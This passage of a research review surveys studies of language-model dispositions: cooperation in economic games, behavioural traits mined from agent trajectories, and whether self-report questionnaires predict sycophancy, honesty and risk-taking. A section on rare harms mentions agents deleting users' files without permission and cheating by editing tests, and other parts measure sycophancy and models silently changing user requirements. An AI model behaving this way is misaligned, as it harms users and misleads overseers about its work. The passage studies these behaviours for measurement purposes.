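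This reversal may be systematic, because repeated rounds and the threat of punishment can make contributing worthwhile even for a selfish player. A risk of loss can do the same, as in the game in the study by Abels and colleagues. Suppose the two players must contribute 10 tokens between them to avoid an 80% chance of losing everything they have kept, and the partner always gives 5. A selfish player with 10 tokens should also give 5, because keeping 5 for certain is better than a 20% chance of keeping 10, so a cooperation rate from such a game can't be read as a measure of generosity.

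How much a model cooperates also depends partly on the other players. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. GPT-4o kept contributing at a very high rate when all four players were GPT-4o. When the two models played together, GPT-4o contributed less and less while o1 began to contribute more, and the large first-round difference between them had nearly disappeared by the end.

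### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

In Li and Shirado's table, the reasoning model gave or cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart in all 12 comparisons, which covered four developers and three games. This is the most general result on cooperation so far, but the size of the drop varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, it was 93 percentage points for Gemini, 4 for Claude and 3 for DeepSeek, though DeepSeek-V3 cooperated so rarely that a larger drop was impossible.

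Most of the pairs consist of different models, which may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied how much a single model reasoned. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly and in 33% when it worked through 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first decision reduced its contributions by 58%.

A weakness of this experiment is that the extra steps may have added a selfish goal as well as more thought. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

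The effect did not extend to punishment. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts in all three punishment games. Those from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished less when they were the victim, but more when the victim was someone else. They also demanded a larger share in the ultimatum game, in which a player can reject an unfair offer and leave both players with nothing. If reasoning simply made models more selfish, they would punish less everywhere, because punishing costs money and these games have no later rounds in which to earn it back.

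Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar drop in cooperation among reasoning models in their longer game. The four direct models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens, and the five reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. However, all five reasoning models came from OpenAI, and three were o3-mini with different amounts of reasoning. That model contributed more when it reasoned more.

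| o3-mini's reasoning effort | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 15 or more | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0% | 7% |
| Medium | 11.1 | 11% | 0% |
| High | 12.6 | 66% | 30% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini contributed more on average, but it sometimes gave most of its tokens and sometimes very few. Its contributions at high effort varied so much (a standard deviation of 8.6 tokens) that the rise in the average is uncertain. Even so, these results do not fit the idea that each extra step of reasoning makes a model less cooperative.

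A better explanation may be that reasoning helps a model find the choice with the highest payoff for itself. That choice is to defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but it may be to contribute in a long game with rewards and punishments, at least while others contribute. The results for gambles fit this explanation, since reasoning also moved older models toward the option with the higher average payoff. If so, reasoning makes models more calculating across tasks, and the effect on cooperation depends on the game.

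Both studies used models released by early 2025, so it is less clear whether the latest models behave this way. The newer models that Abels and colleagues tested put almost no weight on their partner's payoff in any of the three games, which fits the pattern, but that study did not compare the same model with and without reasoning.

A researcher could test the explanation by running each game with reasoning on and off under three prompts: one that asks the model to maximize its own payoff, one that asks it to maximize the group's total, and one that states no goal. If reasoning raises contributions when the goal is the group's total and lowers them when no goal is stated, the model probably defaults to maximizing its own payoff. If reasoning lowers contributions in both cases, the explanation can't be that reasoning helps the model pursue the stated goal.

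## Measuring traits from the records of working agents

All the tests described so far began with a question, game or scenario that a researcher chose. Evidence of a model's tendencies can also come from records of its ordinary work as an agent, when it uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps.

A model only produces text, so an agent also needs a harness, the software that lets the model use tools and returns the results. To fix a bug, for example, the model outputs a request to read a file, and the harness opens the file and sends back its contents. The model then outputs a proposed change and a request to run the tests, and the exchange continues until the work is done. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) define the record of such a run as the ordered list of the model's messages and requests, tool results, harness events and file changes.

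Researchers can use an agent's records to count how often the model tested its work and to see what it did after an error, without asking it anything. Wang and colleagues used such records to identify which of 24 models was running a coding agent, and were correct in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. But they used specially designed coding tasks and needed separate reference records for each harness, so the habits they detected may not carry over to other tasks or harnesses.

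### From 345,667 records to 79 features

Zhao and colleagues looked for habits that carry over across contexts. They collected 345,667 public records from 21 benchmarks. They removed records that were too short, came from specialized versions of models or involved several agents. They kept only models that had done at least two of 12 kinds of task, such as software engineering, web browsing and dialogue with a user. Finally, they took at most 30 records for each combination of model, kind of task and harness. This left 27,803 records from 80 models and 50 harnesses.

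They then described each record with 318 numbers, called features:

- 211 features describe actions. Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, labeled the moves in each step using a scheme from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), which has 10 groups of actions, such as planning, reasoning and executing. The features measure how often each group occurs, which groups occur together, which follows which, and whether they come early or late.
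- 107 features describe language. After removing code and file names, a program counted kinds of words, such as pronouns, polite expressions and negations.

A model that mostly did coding tasks in one harness might seem to have habits that really come from the tasks or the harness. To correct for this, the researchers split each feature into parts:

feature value = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

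They estimated the model, task and harness effects together, then subtracted the task and harness effects. Suppose planning makes up 45% of the moves in a coding record. If the harness usually adds 10 percentage points and coding tasks usually take away 5, the corrected value is 45 − 10 + 5 = 40%. The equation has to include the model effect because otherwise the estimated effect of a harness used mainly by one model would include that model's habits.

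Each corrected feature then had to pass three filters.

| Filter | What it checks | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The feature repeats within one kind of task | 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistency | Models differ in similar ways on different kinds of task | 0.3 | 118 |
| Discriminability | Enough of the variation lies between models (the ICC) | 0.10 | 79 |

The stability filter removes features that depend on a few unusual records. The researchers randomly split each model's records on one kind of task into two halves, averaged the feature in each half, and correlated the two sets of averages across models. They then applied the Spearman-Brown formula to correct for each half having fewer records than the full set. A correlation of 0.54 becomes (2 × 0.54) / (1 + 0.54) = 0.70, which is just enough to pass.

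For the consistency filter, they correlated the models' averages on one kind of task with their averages on another, for pairs of task kinds. The mean of these correlations had to be at least 0.3, a threshold they based on Mischel's limit for people. This threshold is easier to meet here because each model's score on a task is usually an average over many records, whereas Mischel's figure often concerns behavior in a single situation.

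Of the 179 features that repeated within a task, 61 failed this second filter. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, found a similar gap in coding agents. They measured how similar an agent's records were on the features that predicted success. Three Llama agents scored 0.31 to 0.35 across repeated attempts at one task, but only 0.07 to 0.09 across all their records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 0.8 on both. But the Llama agents all used the same harness, so their difference from Claude may come from the software.

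The third filter removed features on which the models hardly differed. Of the 79 that remained, 31 describe actions and 48 describe language.

### Six factors

Many of these features overlap. A model that plans at nearly every step will also plan often after reasoning, after executing and in the last third of the run. Factor analysis combines features that tend to be high in the same models into a few scores, called factors. Zhao and colleagues found two factors for actions and four for language, and named them afterward.

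| Factor | A high score means that the model | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | states what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | analyzes what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano |
| Talkative | writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, MiniMax M2.1 |
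| Responsible | uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Energetic | narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | uses many negations and words such as "all" and "never" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniMax M2.1 |

Some of the factors' names describe broader traits than their features measure. A model can score as responsible by writing "please" and "we" throughout a task, even if it handles the task carelessly. The factors also correlated only weakly with the models' self-reported personality. The strongest correlation between a factor and the matching Big Five trait was 0.20, in the opposite direction from the one expected.

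Newer models tended to be more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and less responsible (−0.68), energetic (−0.53), talkative (−0.36) and deliberate (−0.24). Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agent work rewards terse, planned execution over the conversational style of earlier models.

More planful models completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.38). The researchers also conclude that planning directly helps models succeed, but the correlation doesn't establish this, because newer models tend to be more capable for many other reasons. Asking the same model to plan more in some runs and less in others would be a better test.

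Planfulness scores may also depend on how much reasoning a record contains, because the analysis included visible reasoning and some developers hide or shorten their models' reasoning. This could partly explain why nearly all OpenAI models scored below average. It is probably not the only reason, since the two GPT-OSS models, whose reasoning is visible, also scored low.

### How stable the traits are

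The study concludes that models carry stable traits across tasks and harnesses. An ICC of 0.10 is weak evidence for this, because up to 90% of the variation left after the corrections can be between records of the same model. The highest ICC among the 79 features was 0.49, for use of the word "we". Only four features, all about language, reached 0.37, the average repeatability of animal behavior.

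Models can have real differences even when the ICC is low. With an ICC of 0.10, averages over 30 records would still correlate at 0.77 by the Spearman-Brown formula. The factors can therefore describe how a model tends to work over many runs, but they do little to predict its next run.

The resulting traits are consistent partly because the analysis kept only features that were consistent. With this many records, chance alone is unlikely to have produced 79 passing features, so some stable differences are probably real. But three-quarters of the 318 features failed at least one filter, so the result does not mean that agents' behavior is consistent in general.

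The action labels are another weakness. One person labeled 56 steps for comparison with GPT-OSS 120B's labels. Agreement was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet 20 of the 31 action features involve planning or reasoning. Random labeling errors would mostly hide differences between models, but systematic errors could create false ones. For example, if GPT-OSS labeled every "Now I will" as planning, models that habitually wrote that phrase would appear to plan more.

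The correction for harnesses is approximate because it assumes that each harness shifts every model's behavior by the same amount. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared coding agents by how often they used each kind of action, on a scale where 0 means identical behavior. Claude 3.5's behavior differed by 0.533 between two harnesses, slightly more than the difference between generations of one model family (0.518). This is an extreme case, since one of the harnesses makes the model follow a largely fixed procedure, but it shows how much a harness can affect behavior.

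Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the published scores, once under its general name and once under a dated one. The two entries are probably the same model, so comparing them provides an unplanned test of the corrections. On five factors, their scores differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, less than the roughly 1.1 expected for two randomly chosen models. On the absolutist factor, they are 2.38 and −0.66, about three standard deviations apart. This is only one model, but it suggests that the absolutist factor in particular may depend on where the records came from.

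The models are also not independent. The 78 with published scores come from 11 developers, and 32 of them are from OpenAI or Anthropic. Models from different companies can also be related. Oderinwale included a model built on Qwen and trained on records of Claude 3.7, and it differed from Claude 3.7 by 0.250, about half the distance between other pairs. Meyer and colleagues say that what should count as one individual when comparing models is an open question.

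To check whether their results depended on any one kind of task, Zhao and colleagues removed each of the 12 kinds in turn and repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of features. On average, 87% of the action features and 94% of the language features that passed in either the full or the reduced analysis passed in both. The planful and deliberate factors reappeared every time, with a similarity of at least 0.97 out of 1. But the absolutist factor's similarity fell to 0.61 without the software engineering tasks, and the factor had no counterpart without the dialogue tasks.

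This is good evidence that the two action factors don't come from a single kind of task. But each repeat used most of the same records, and the researchers compared the factors, not the models' scores on them. They also didn't repeat the analysis with each developer's models left out in turn, so the factors may partly reflect habits shared by a few companies' models. A stronger check would be to choose the features and factors using some tasks, then test whether they predict how the models rank on the others.

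Ability is unlikely to explain all of the differences in working style between models. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 models by the probability each assigned to the actions in a shared set of records. In a simulated household, similarities between models remained after the researchers accounted for success rates and model size.

### Choices in everyday tasks

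*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also derived its dimensions from agents' behavior, but it gave every model the same tasks. Three researchers and three models read 408 records of agents doing everyday jobs, such as limiting a child's tablet use, and noted where the agents had chosen different reasonable approaches. They merged 716 proposed differences into 23 dimensions, including whether an agent asks the user questions, whether it states its assumptions and whether it explains that the user's requirements conflict.

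The researchers then ran 18 models three times on each of 86 new tasks, with a simulated user. Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions and offered an alternative when requirements conflicted. Qwen and Google models more often filled in missing details or changed a requirement without making this clear.

To test whether these profiles depended on the tasks, Song and colleagues repeatedly split the 86 tasks into random halves. They built each model's profile from one half and looked for the most similar profile among those built from the other half. The closest match was the same model 89.9% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. In the remaining cases, it was always a model from the same family.

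This is clearer evidence of lasting differences than a correlation of 0.3, and the labels were more reliable. The judge model's agreement with the majority of three people was 0.83, compared with the 0.30 above on a similar scale, although the researchers picked this judge because it agreed best. The design is narrower, however, because all the models used the same four tools and the same system prompt. The study therefore can't show whether their habits would persist in a different harness. A few distinctive habits, such as decorating answers with symbols, might also be enough to recognize a model even if the other dimensions varied from task to task.

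Some of the habits were hard to change. When the researchers instructed Gemma 4 12B to adopt its rarest behavior on each dimension, the average frequency of those behaviors rose only from 3.3% to 21.5%. The use of decorative symbols rose from 3.2% to 96.5%, while instructions about missing information had no effect. Where the instructions had little effect, the cause could be lasting habits or difficulty following the instructions.

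Neither study measured risk-taking or honesty directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, came closer to measuring these traits with 3,200 scenarios, each a choice between two reasonable actions. They took their 20 dimensions from human questionnaires rather than deriving them from behavior. They tested nine models in four settings, in which the model decided for itself, gave everyday advice, advised on a task or did the task.

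Within one setting, a model's profile from half of the scenarios correlated at 0.93 with its profile from the other half. A model's profiles from different settings correlated at 0.76 on average, with values from 0.37 to 0.97. These correlations compare each model with itself across the 20 dimensions, so they don't show that the models differ from one another.

### Rare and harmful behavior

Averages over ordinary records reveal little about behavior that occurs once in a thousand runs. If a model deletes a user's files without permission at that rate, 30 records have a 97% chance of containing no example. When none of 30 independent runs shows the behavior, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

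Zhao and colleagues' method would probably discard such behavior even if it occurred. The stability filter removes features that depend on a few unusual runs, including any that are zero in nearly every record. The general labels don't distinguish the behavior either, because "executing" can cover both a harmless command and a destructive one.

The sample can't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Its records come from benchmarks, where an agent may never have a reason or an opportunity to misbehave, and the researchers balanced successful and failed runs where they could. One source, a collection from the AI evaluation organization METR, does contain behavior that undermines tests, but METR deliberately prompted some of it, so it doesn't occur there at the rate it would in ordinary use.

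Estimating a harmful tendency requires counting opportunities as well as acts. To measure how often agents cheat on tests, for example, a researcher would select runs in which the agent could have edited the tests and record how often it did, keeping separate counts for each kind of task and harness. The researcher would need about 3,000 such runs with no cheating to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, and that conclusion would apply only to situations like the ones sampled.

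## Testing whether questionnaires predict behavior

Collecting thousands of agent runs is slow and expensive, whereas a model can answer a 44-question personality test in minutes. If the answers forecast behavior, developers could screen models with questionnaires and run agent tests only on those with worrying scores. A questionnaire whose answers forecast behavior has predictive validity. To establish this, researchers must compare the answers with separately measured behavior.

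### The case for questionnaires

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed case that questionnaires predict models' behavior. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. The researchers gave 18 models two tests of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), one with 300 items and one with 44. To get many sets of answers from each model, they combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing the items and five ways of presenting the answer options, which made 1,250 versions of each test.

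In GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.90 on average. In base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, the scores were almost unrelated. In most of the larger instruction-trained models, personality scores were related to answers about mood, aggression and creativity in much the same way as in people.

The researchers then used adjectives such as "talkative" to set a trait at one of nine levels and had four models write social media posts. For all four models, the personality expressed in the posts matched the intended one well.

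So larger models can portray a character consistently on a questionnaire and in free text. But as with the ADHD characters described earlier, a model can do this by following the prompt, whatever its own tendencies are. The study also compared each model only with itself under different prompts, so it did not test whether a model that describes itself as more agreeable than other models also acts more agreeably.

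### Steadier answers, unreliable predictions

Han and colleagues compared language models' questionnaire answers with their behavior in laboratory tasks. They first gave questionnaires to six base models and their instruction-trained versions. The trained versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Their answers also varied 40% less on the Big Five traits and 45% less on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals.

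Steadier answers did not make the questionnaires good predictors of behavior. The researchers tested 12 instruction-trained models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and social bias. They used research on people to predict the direction of the link between each trait and task. Agreeable people, for example, tend to give in to others more. Only about 24% of these links were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

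About 5% of links should be significant by chance alone, so some of these may be real. But a questionnaire is of little use if a high agreeableness score could mean either more sycophancy or less.

The larger models did somewhat better. The links ran in the same direction as in humans in 82% of cases for Qwen3 235B, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only Qwen's figure was clearly above 50%, and one such result among 12 models could arise by chance.

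However, the study's design made it unlikely to find a link between questionnaire answers and behavior. For each model, the analysis looked for this link across runs with different temperatures and system prompts, and controlled for the effects of those settings. Much of the remaining variation was random differences between runs. A questionnaire in one conversation can't predict random variation in another, so the study could have missed a lasting tendency.

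### Comparing models or comparing settings

A questionnaire can predict how one model's behavior changes between settings without predicting which models are more cautious than others. In this invented example, three models rate their own caution from 1 to 5 and then choose between gambles, once with a plain system prompt and once with one that mentions safety.

| Model | Self-rated caution, plain prompt | Risky choices, plain prompt | Self-rated caution, safety prompt | Risky choices, safety prompt |
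|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 60% | 4.6 | 50% |
| B | 3.2 | 40% | 3.6 | 30% |
| C | 2.2 | 20% | 2.6 | 10% |

Within each model, a higher self-rating for caution goes with fewer risky choices. Between models, a higher self-rating goes with more risky choices, because A has the highest self-rating and takes the most risks. A company could use this questionnaire to monitor one model as its prompts change, but not to choose the most cautious of the three, because it would pick A.

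Serapio-García and colleagues tested whether questionnaire scores predict behavior across different settings of one model, and Han and colleagues mostly did the same. Testing whether scores predict differences between models requires comparing many models' scores with their behavior. In the agent records described earlier, for instance, working styles were only weakly related to self-reported personality.

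### From statements to advice

A questionnaire might fail to predict behavior because its statements have little to do with the behavior being tested. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tried to rule this out with STAR, a method that derives the behavioral test from the questionnaire statements. They collected 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from published questionnaires, of which 155 made sense as statements about giving advice. For example, a statement about seeing an argument from the other person's side became a recommendation that an upset person should see the other side.

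A language model turned each statement into 16 scenarios with two possible actions, one that fit the statement and one that went against it. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked work dates or savings. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 remained. Ten other people chose the better action in each. Then 25 models were told to commit to one action and gave advice in their own words, 20 times per scenario.

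The researchers compared self-reports with advice only in scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed. When nearly everyone prefers one action, a model may recommend it because it is obviously right, regardless of the model's general leaning. This rule excluded the Iceland trip, where all ten people preferred to wait.

All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weak evidence by itself, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to a rate of 50%. These scenarios also divided people by design, so a model above 50% is not necessarily more impulsive than people are.

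Comparing models with each other matters more for prediction. Self-ratings often did not predict which models would give more impulsive, assertive or empathetic advice. One reason may be that the models' advice was too similar to rank reliably. On average, ten models from different families chose the same action at least 83% of the time, even when people were evenly split.

The paper concludes that self-reports cannot forecast concrete behavior. In a summary for Google's research blog, *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, three of the researchers wrote only of potential limitations (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026), a more cautious claim that fits the evidence better. Advice is also only one kind of behavior, and a model that advises users to act on impulse could still check its own work carefully.

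### A questionnaire written for models

Human questionnaires may ask about the wrong things, such as parties and moods. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis produced five traits:

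- Responsiveness is adapting to the user and giving structured, engaged replies.
- Deference is staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- Guardedness is caution, including refusing ambiguous requests.
- Boldness is giving original, confident opinions.
- Verbosity is adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every trait, and the same traits appeared in both halves of the data.

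To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 replies, five from each of 25 models to each of 20 ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five traits, and three model judges rated all 2,500. The table gives correlations across the models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
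| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

On average, self-reports correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09. The ratings were noisy, but noise does not explain the result for guardedness, which people rated more reliably than any other trait and on which they largely agreed with the model judges. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

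Verbosity is the partial exception. Self-reported verbosity had a correlation of 0.40 with people's verbosity ratings. The reliability of those ratings was 0.31, so even a perfect questionnaire could correlate with them at no more than about √0.31 = 0.56, and 0.40 is 71% of that limit. But with 25 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so the true correlation could be zero. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words in a reply.

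The format of the items also mattered. Contreras had written some items as ratings of general statements and others as choices in short scenarios. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, even when the items concerned the same behavior. A poor result with one format therefore doesn't prove that every kind of self-report would fail.

### When model judges agree with self-reports

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire predicted behavior.

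Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the judges' agreement with the self-reports, since the correlation rose to 0.67 when Contreras held these features constant. Perhaps models learn similar ideas of what a good assistant is like and apply them both when they describe themselves and when they judge others. If so, adding more model judges would not correct this bias, because they would share it.

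The evidence for such a shared bias is only suggestive. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was just significant (p = 0.04), and the p-value was not corrected for testing several traits. With 25 models, sampling error could also produce this pattern if self-reports, judges and people all reflected the same trait to different degrees.

The judges' bias is easier to identify for verbosity. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in the replies, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges largely measured length, while people distinguished long answers from padded ones.

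### Stated values and actual choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences (what people say they want) from revealed preferences (what their choices imply), and the same comparison is possible for a model's values. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, used a 40-item questionnaire about ten values, such as security and achievement. They also turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 questions, each with four actions that served different values.

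Across the ten values, the models' questionnaire scores correlated with their choices at 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people. Models and people therefore had a similar gap between what they endorsed and what they chose.

These correlations show whether the values a respondent rates highly are also the ones it chooses most often, but not whether a questionnaire can distinguish one model from another. Distinguishing the models was nearly impossible here because the choice patterns of any two of the ten correlated at 0.99 or more. Between pairs of people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

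The size of the gap also depends on whether the test allows neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which value mattered more in every possible pair from a set of 16, then compared the resulting ranking with one based on choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

When the models had to pick a side in both the questions about values and the dilemmas, the match between the two rankings varied widely. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" to the questions about values, the match improved considerably for many models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. The researchers discarded neutral answers, which left mainly the comparisons where a model had a clear preference. But when models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

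None of these correlations is the single correct one. The correlation of 0.7 applies to a model's clear preferences in situations where it has to act. A report should therefore give the share of neutral answers alongside the correlation. A test should allow neutral answers only if the model could also decline to choose in actual use.

When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of its values into the system prompt, the model's choices often matched that ranking less well than before.

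### Asking about a specific intention

The questionnaire statement "I see myself as someone who is cautious" could refer to driving, money or manners. A question about how a person intends to play a particular card game is much more specific. In people, Big Five scores rarely correlate with a specific behavior above about 0.20, while stated intentions correlate with it at about 0.47.

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether specific questions also predict behavior better for language models. They based their questions on Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behavior, from social psychology. According to this theory, behavior follows from an intention, which depends on the person's attitude to the behavior, perceived social pressure and sense of control. Each question names the action and the situation, such as turning over cards carefully in this game.

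The study covered 11 models and four behaviors:

- For risk-taking, the models played the Columbia Card Task.
- For sycophancy, a user disagreed with their answer to a moral dilemma.
- For honesty, they stated their confidence in factual answers and then stated it again on review.
- For implicit bias, they paired words with social groups, and the score measured how far the pairings followed stereotypes.

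For each behavior, the researchers asked questions about one of two opposite approaches, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. They combined these with three temperatures, three system prompts and three random seeds (numbers that control the random word choice), which gave 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 observations per model and behavior. The researchers did not prompt the model to act as it had said it would.

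In one arm of the experiment, each model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation. In the other, it did them in separate conversations with the same settings. The first two columns of the table give the average correlation between self-report and behavior within a model. The last column gives the correlation between a model's behavior in the two arms.

| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behavior in both arms |
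|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking with an average correlation of 0.40, similar to the correlations found in people. The most predictive Big Five traits reached correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07 with the same three behaviors. Three of the 88 correlations between a trait and a behavior were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

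For implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to make more stereotyped pairings. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it.

The correlations behind these averages varied widely between models. Within a single conversation, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku but −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had said. A questionnaire that predicts one Claude model's behavior may therefore not predict another's.

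### Priming or a common cause

A model's questionnaire answers could match its behavior for two reasons. The first is priming, where the answers influence the behavior. For example, if a model has just written that it would keep its position when challenged, that statement is still in the conversation when a user objects, and the model responds consistently with it. The second is a common cause, where something else shapes both the answers and the behavior, so they match even if the answers are not in the conversation.

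Moving the questionnaire to a separate conversation removes priming but leaves any common cause in place, so it distinguishes the two. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07, so the original link was almost entirely due to priming. Self-reports correlated at 0.59 between the two arms, which indicates that the link disappeared because the behavior changed when the questions were absent. For honesty, most of the link remained (0.53), which suggests a common cause.

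When the questionnaire and the behavior test were in separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) clearly kept a positive link between the two, averaged over the behaviors. Qwen3 235B, the only model with a clear result in the earlier study by Han and colleagues, fell from 0.72 in the same conversation to −0.14 in separate ones.

Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the remaining correlations to the models' training. But each correlation is calculated across 54 observations of a single model, and its training is the same in all of them, so differences in training cannot explain why the two scores rise and fall together. The variation must come from what the two conversations share, such as the system prompt, or from the two opposite approaches in the questions. Training can still determine how a model reacts to these. Only a comparison between models could show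 whether training gives some of them a lasting tendency that both measures reflect.

The scoring may also affect the last column of the table. The researchers reversed the behavior scores for one of the two opposite approaches, so that a higher score always meant behavior closer to the approach in the questions. Suppose a model's bias is 0.3 in every conversation. After the reversal, its scores in both arms are 0.3 for one approach and −0.3 for the other, so the two arms correlate perfectly even though the behavior never varied. If the researchers also used reversed scores for this column, the 0.98 for implicit bias shows that the bias persists, but not that it is stronger in some settings than in others. Reversed scores could also help explain why some models had correlations as extreme as −0.96 for sycophancy, which random variation between separate conversations would not produce.

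### Agreeable characters and sycophancy

If self-reports and behavior had a common source, a persona prompt that changed one should also change the other. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, then used logistic regression to check whether the scores predicted which runs had used this instruction. Logistic regression estimates how the odds of an outcome change with a score.

With other traits held constant, runs that scored one standard deviation higher on agreeableness had about 50 times the odds of having used the persona. For sycophancy, the odds hardly changed (a factor of 1.03). Two other versions of the persona prompt gave similar results for agreeableness and small or inconsistent ones for sycophancy. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed self-reports but not risk-taking.

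*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. The researchers had 13 small open models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated how agreeable each character was and then, in character, answered 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often.

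The table shows five of the models. The percentages are sycophancy rates, with partial agreement counting as half.

| Model | No character | Average over characters | Correlation with agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 5% | 0.87 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 6% | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 32% | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 39% | 40% | −0.48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 59% | −0.20 |

The two studies may disagree mostly because they made different comparisons. Shah and colleagues compared agreeable characters with disagreeable ones, while Han and colleagues compared an agreeable character with no character at all. In Llama 3.1 8B, playing almost any character reduced sycophancy. Sycophancy rates had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across characters, so a character two standard deviations more agreeable than average should have a rate of about 5 + 2 × 0.87 × 8 = 19%. That is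 well above the average character's 5% but below the model's 36% without a character.

An agreeable persona can therefore be more sycophantic than a disagreeable one but less sycophantic than the plain model. To learn whether adding a friendly persona makes a product more sycophantic, a developer needs to compare the persona with the plain model.

The tasks also differed. Imitating a friendly tone is more likely to lead a model to agree with an opinion than to abandon an earlier answer. Shah and colleagues scored replies by matching keywords and patterns, which may miss agreement that a character expresses in an unusual style. This could explain some of the drop from 36% to 5%.

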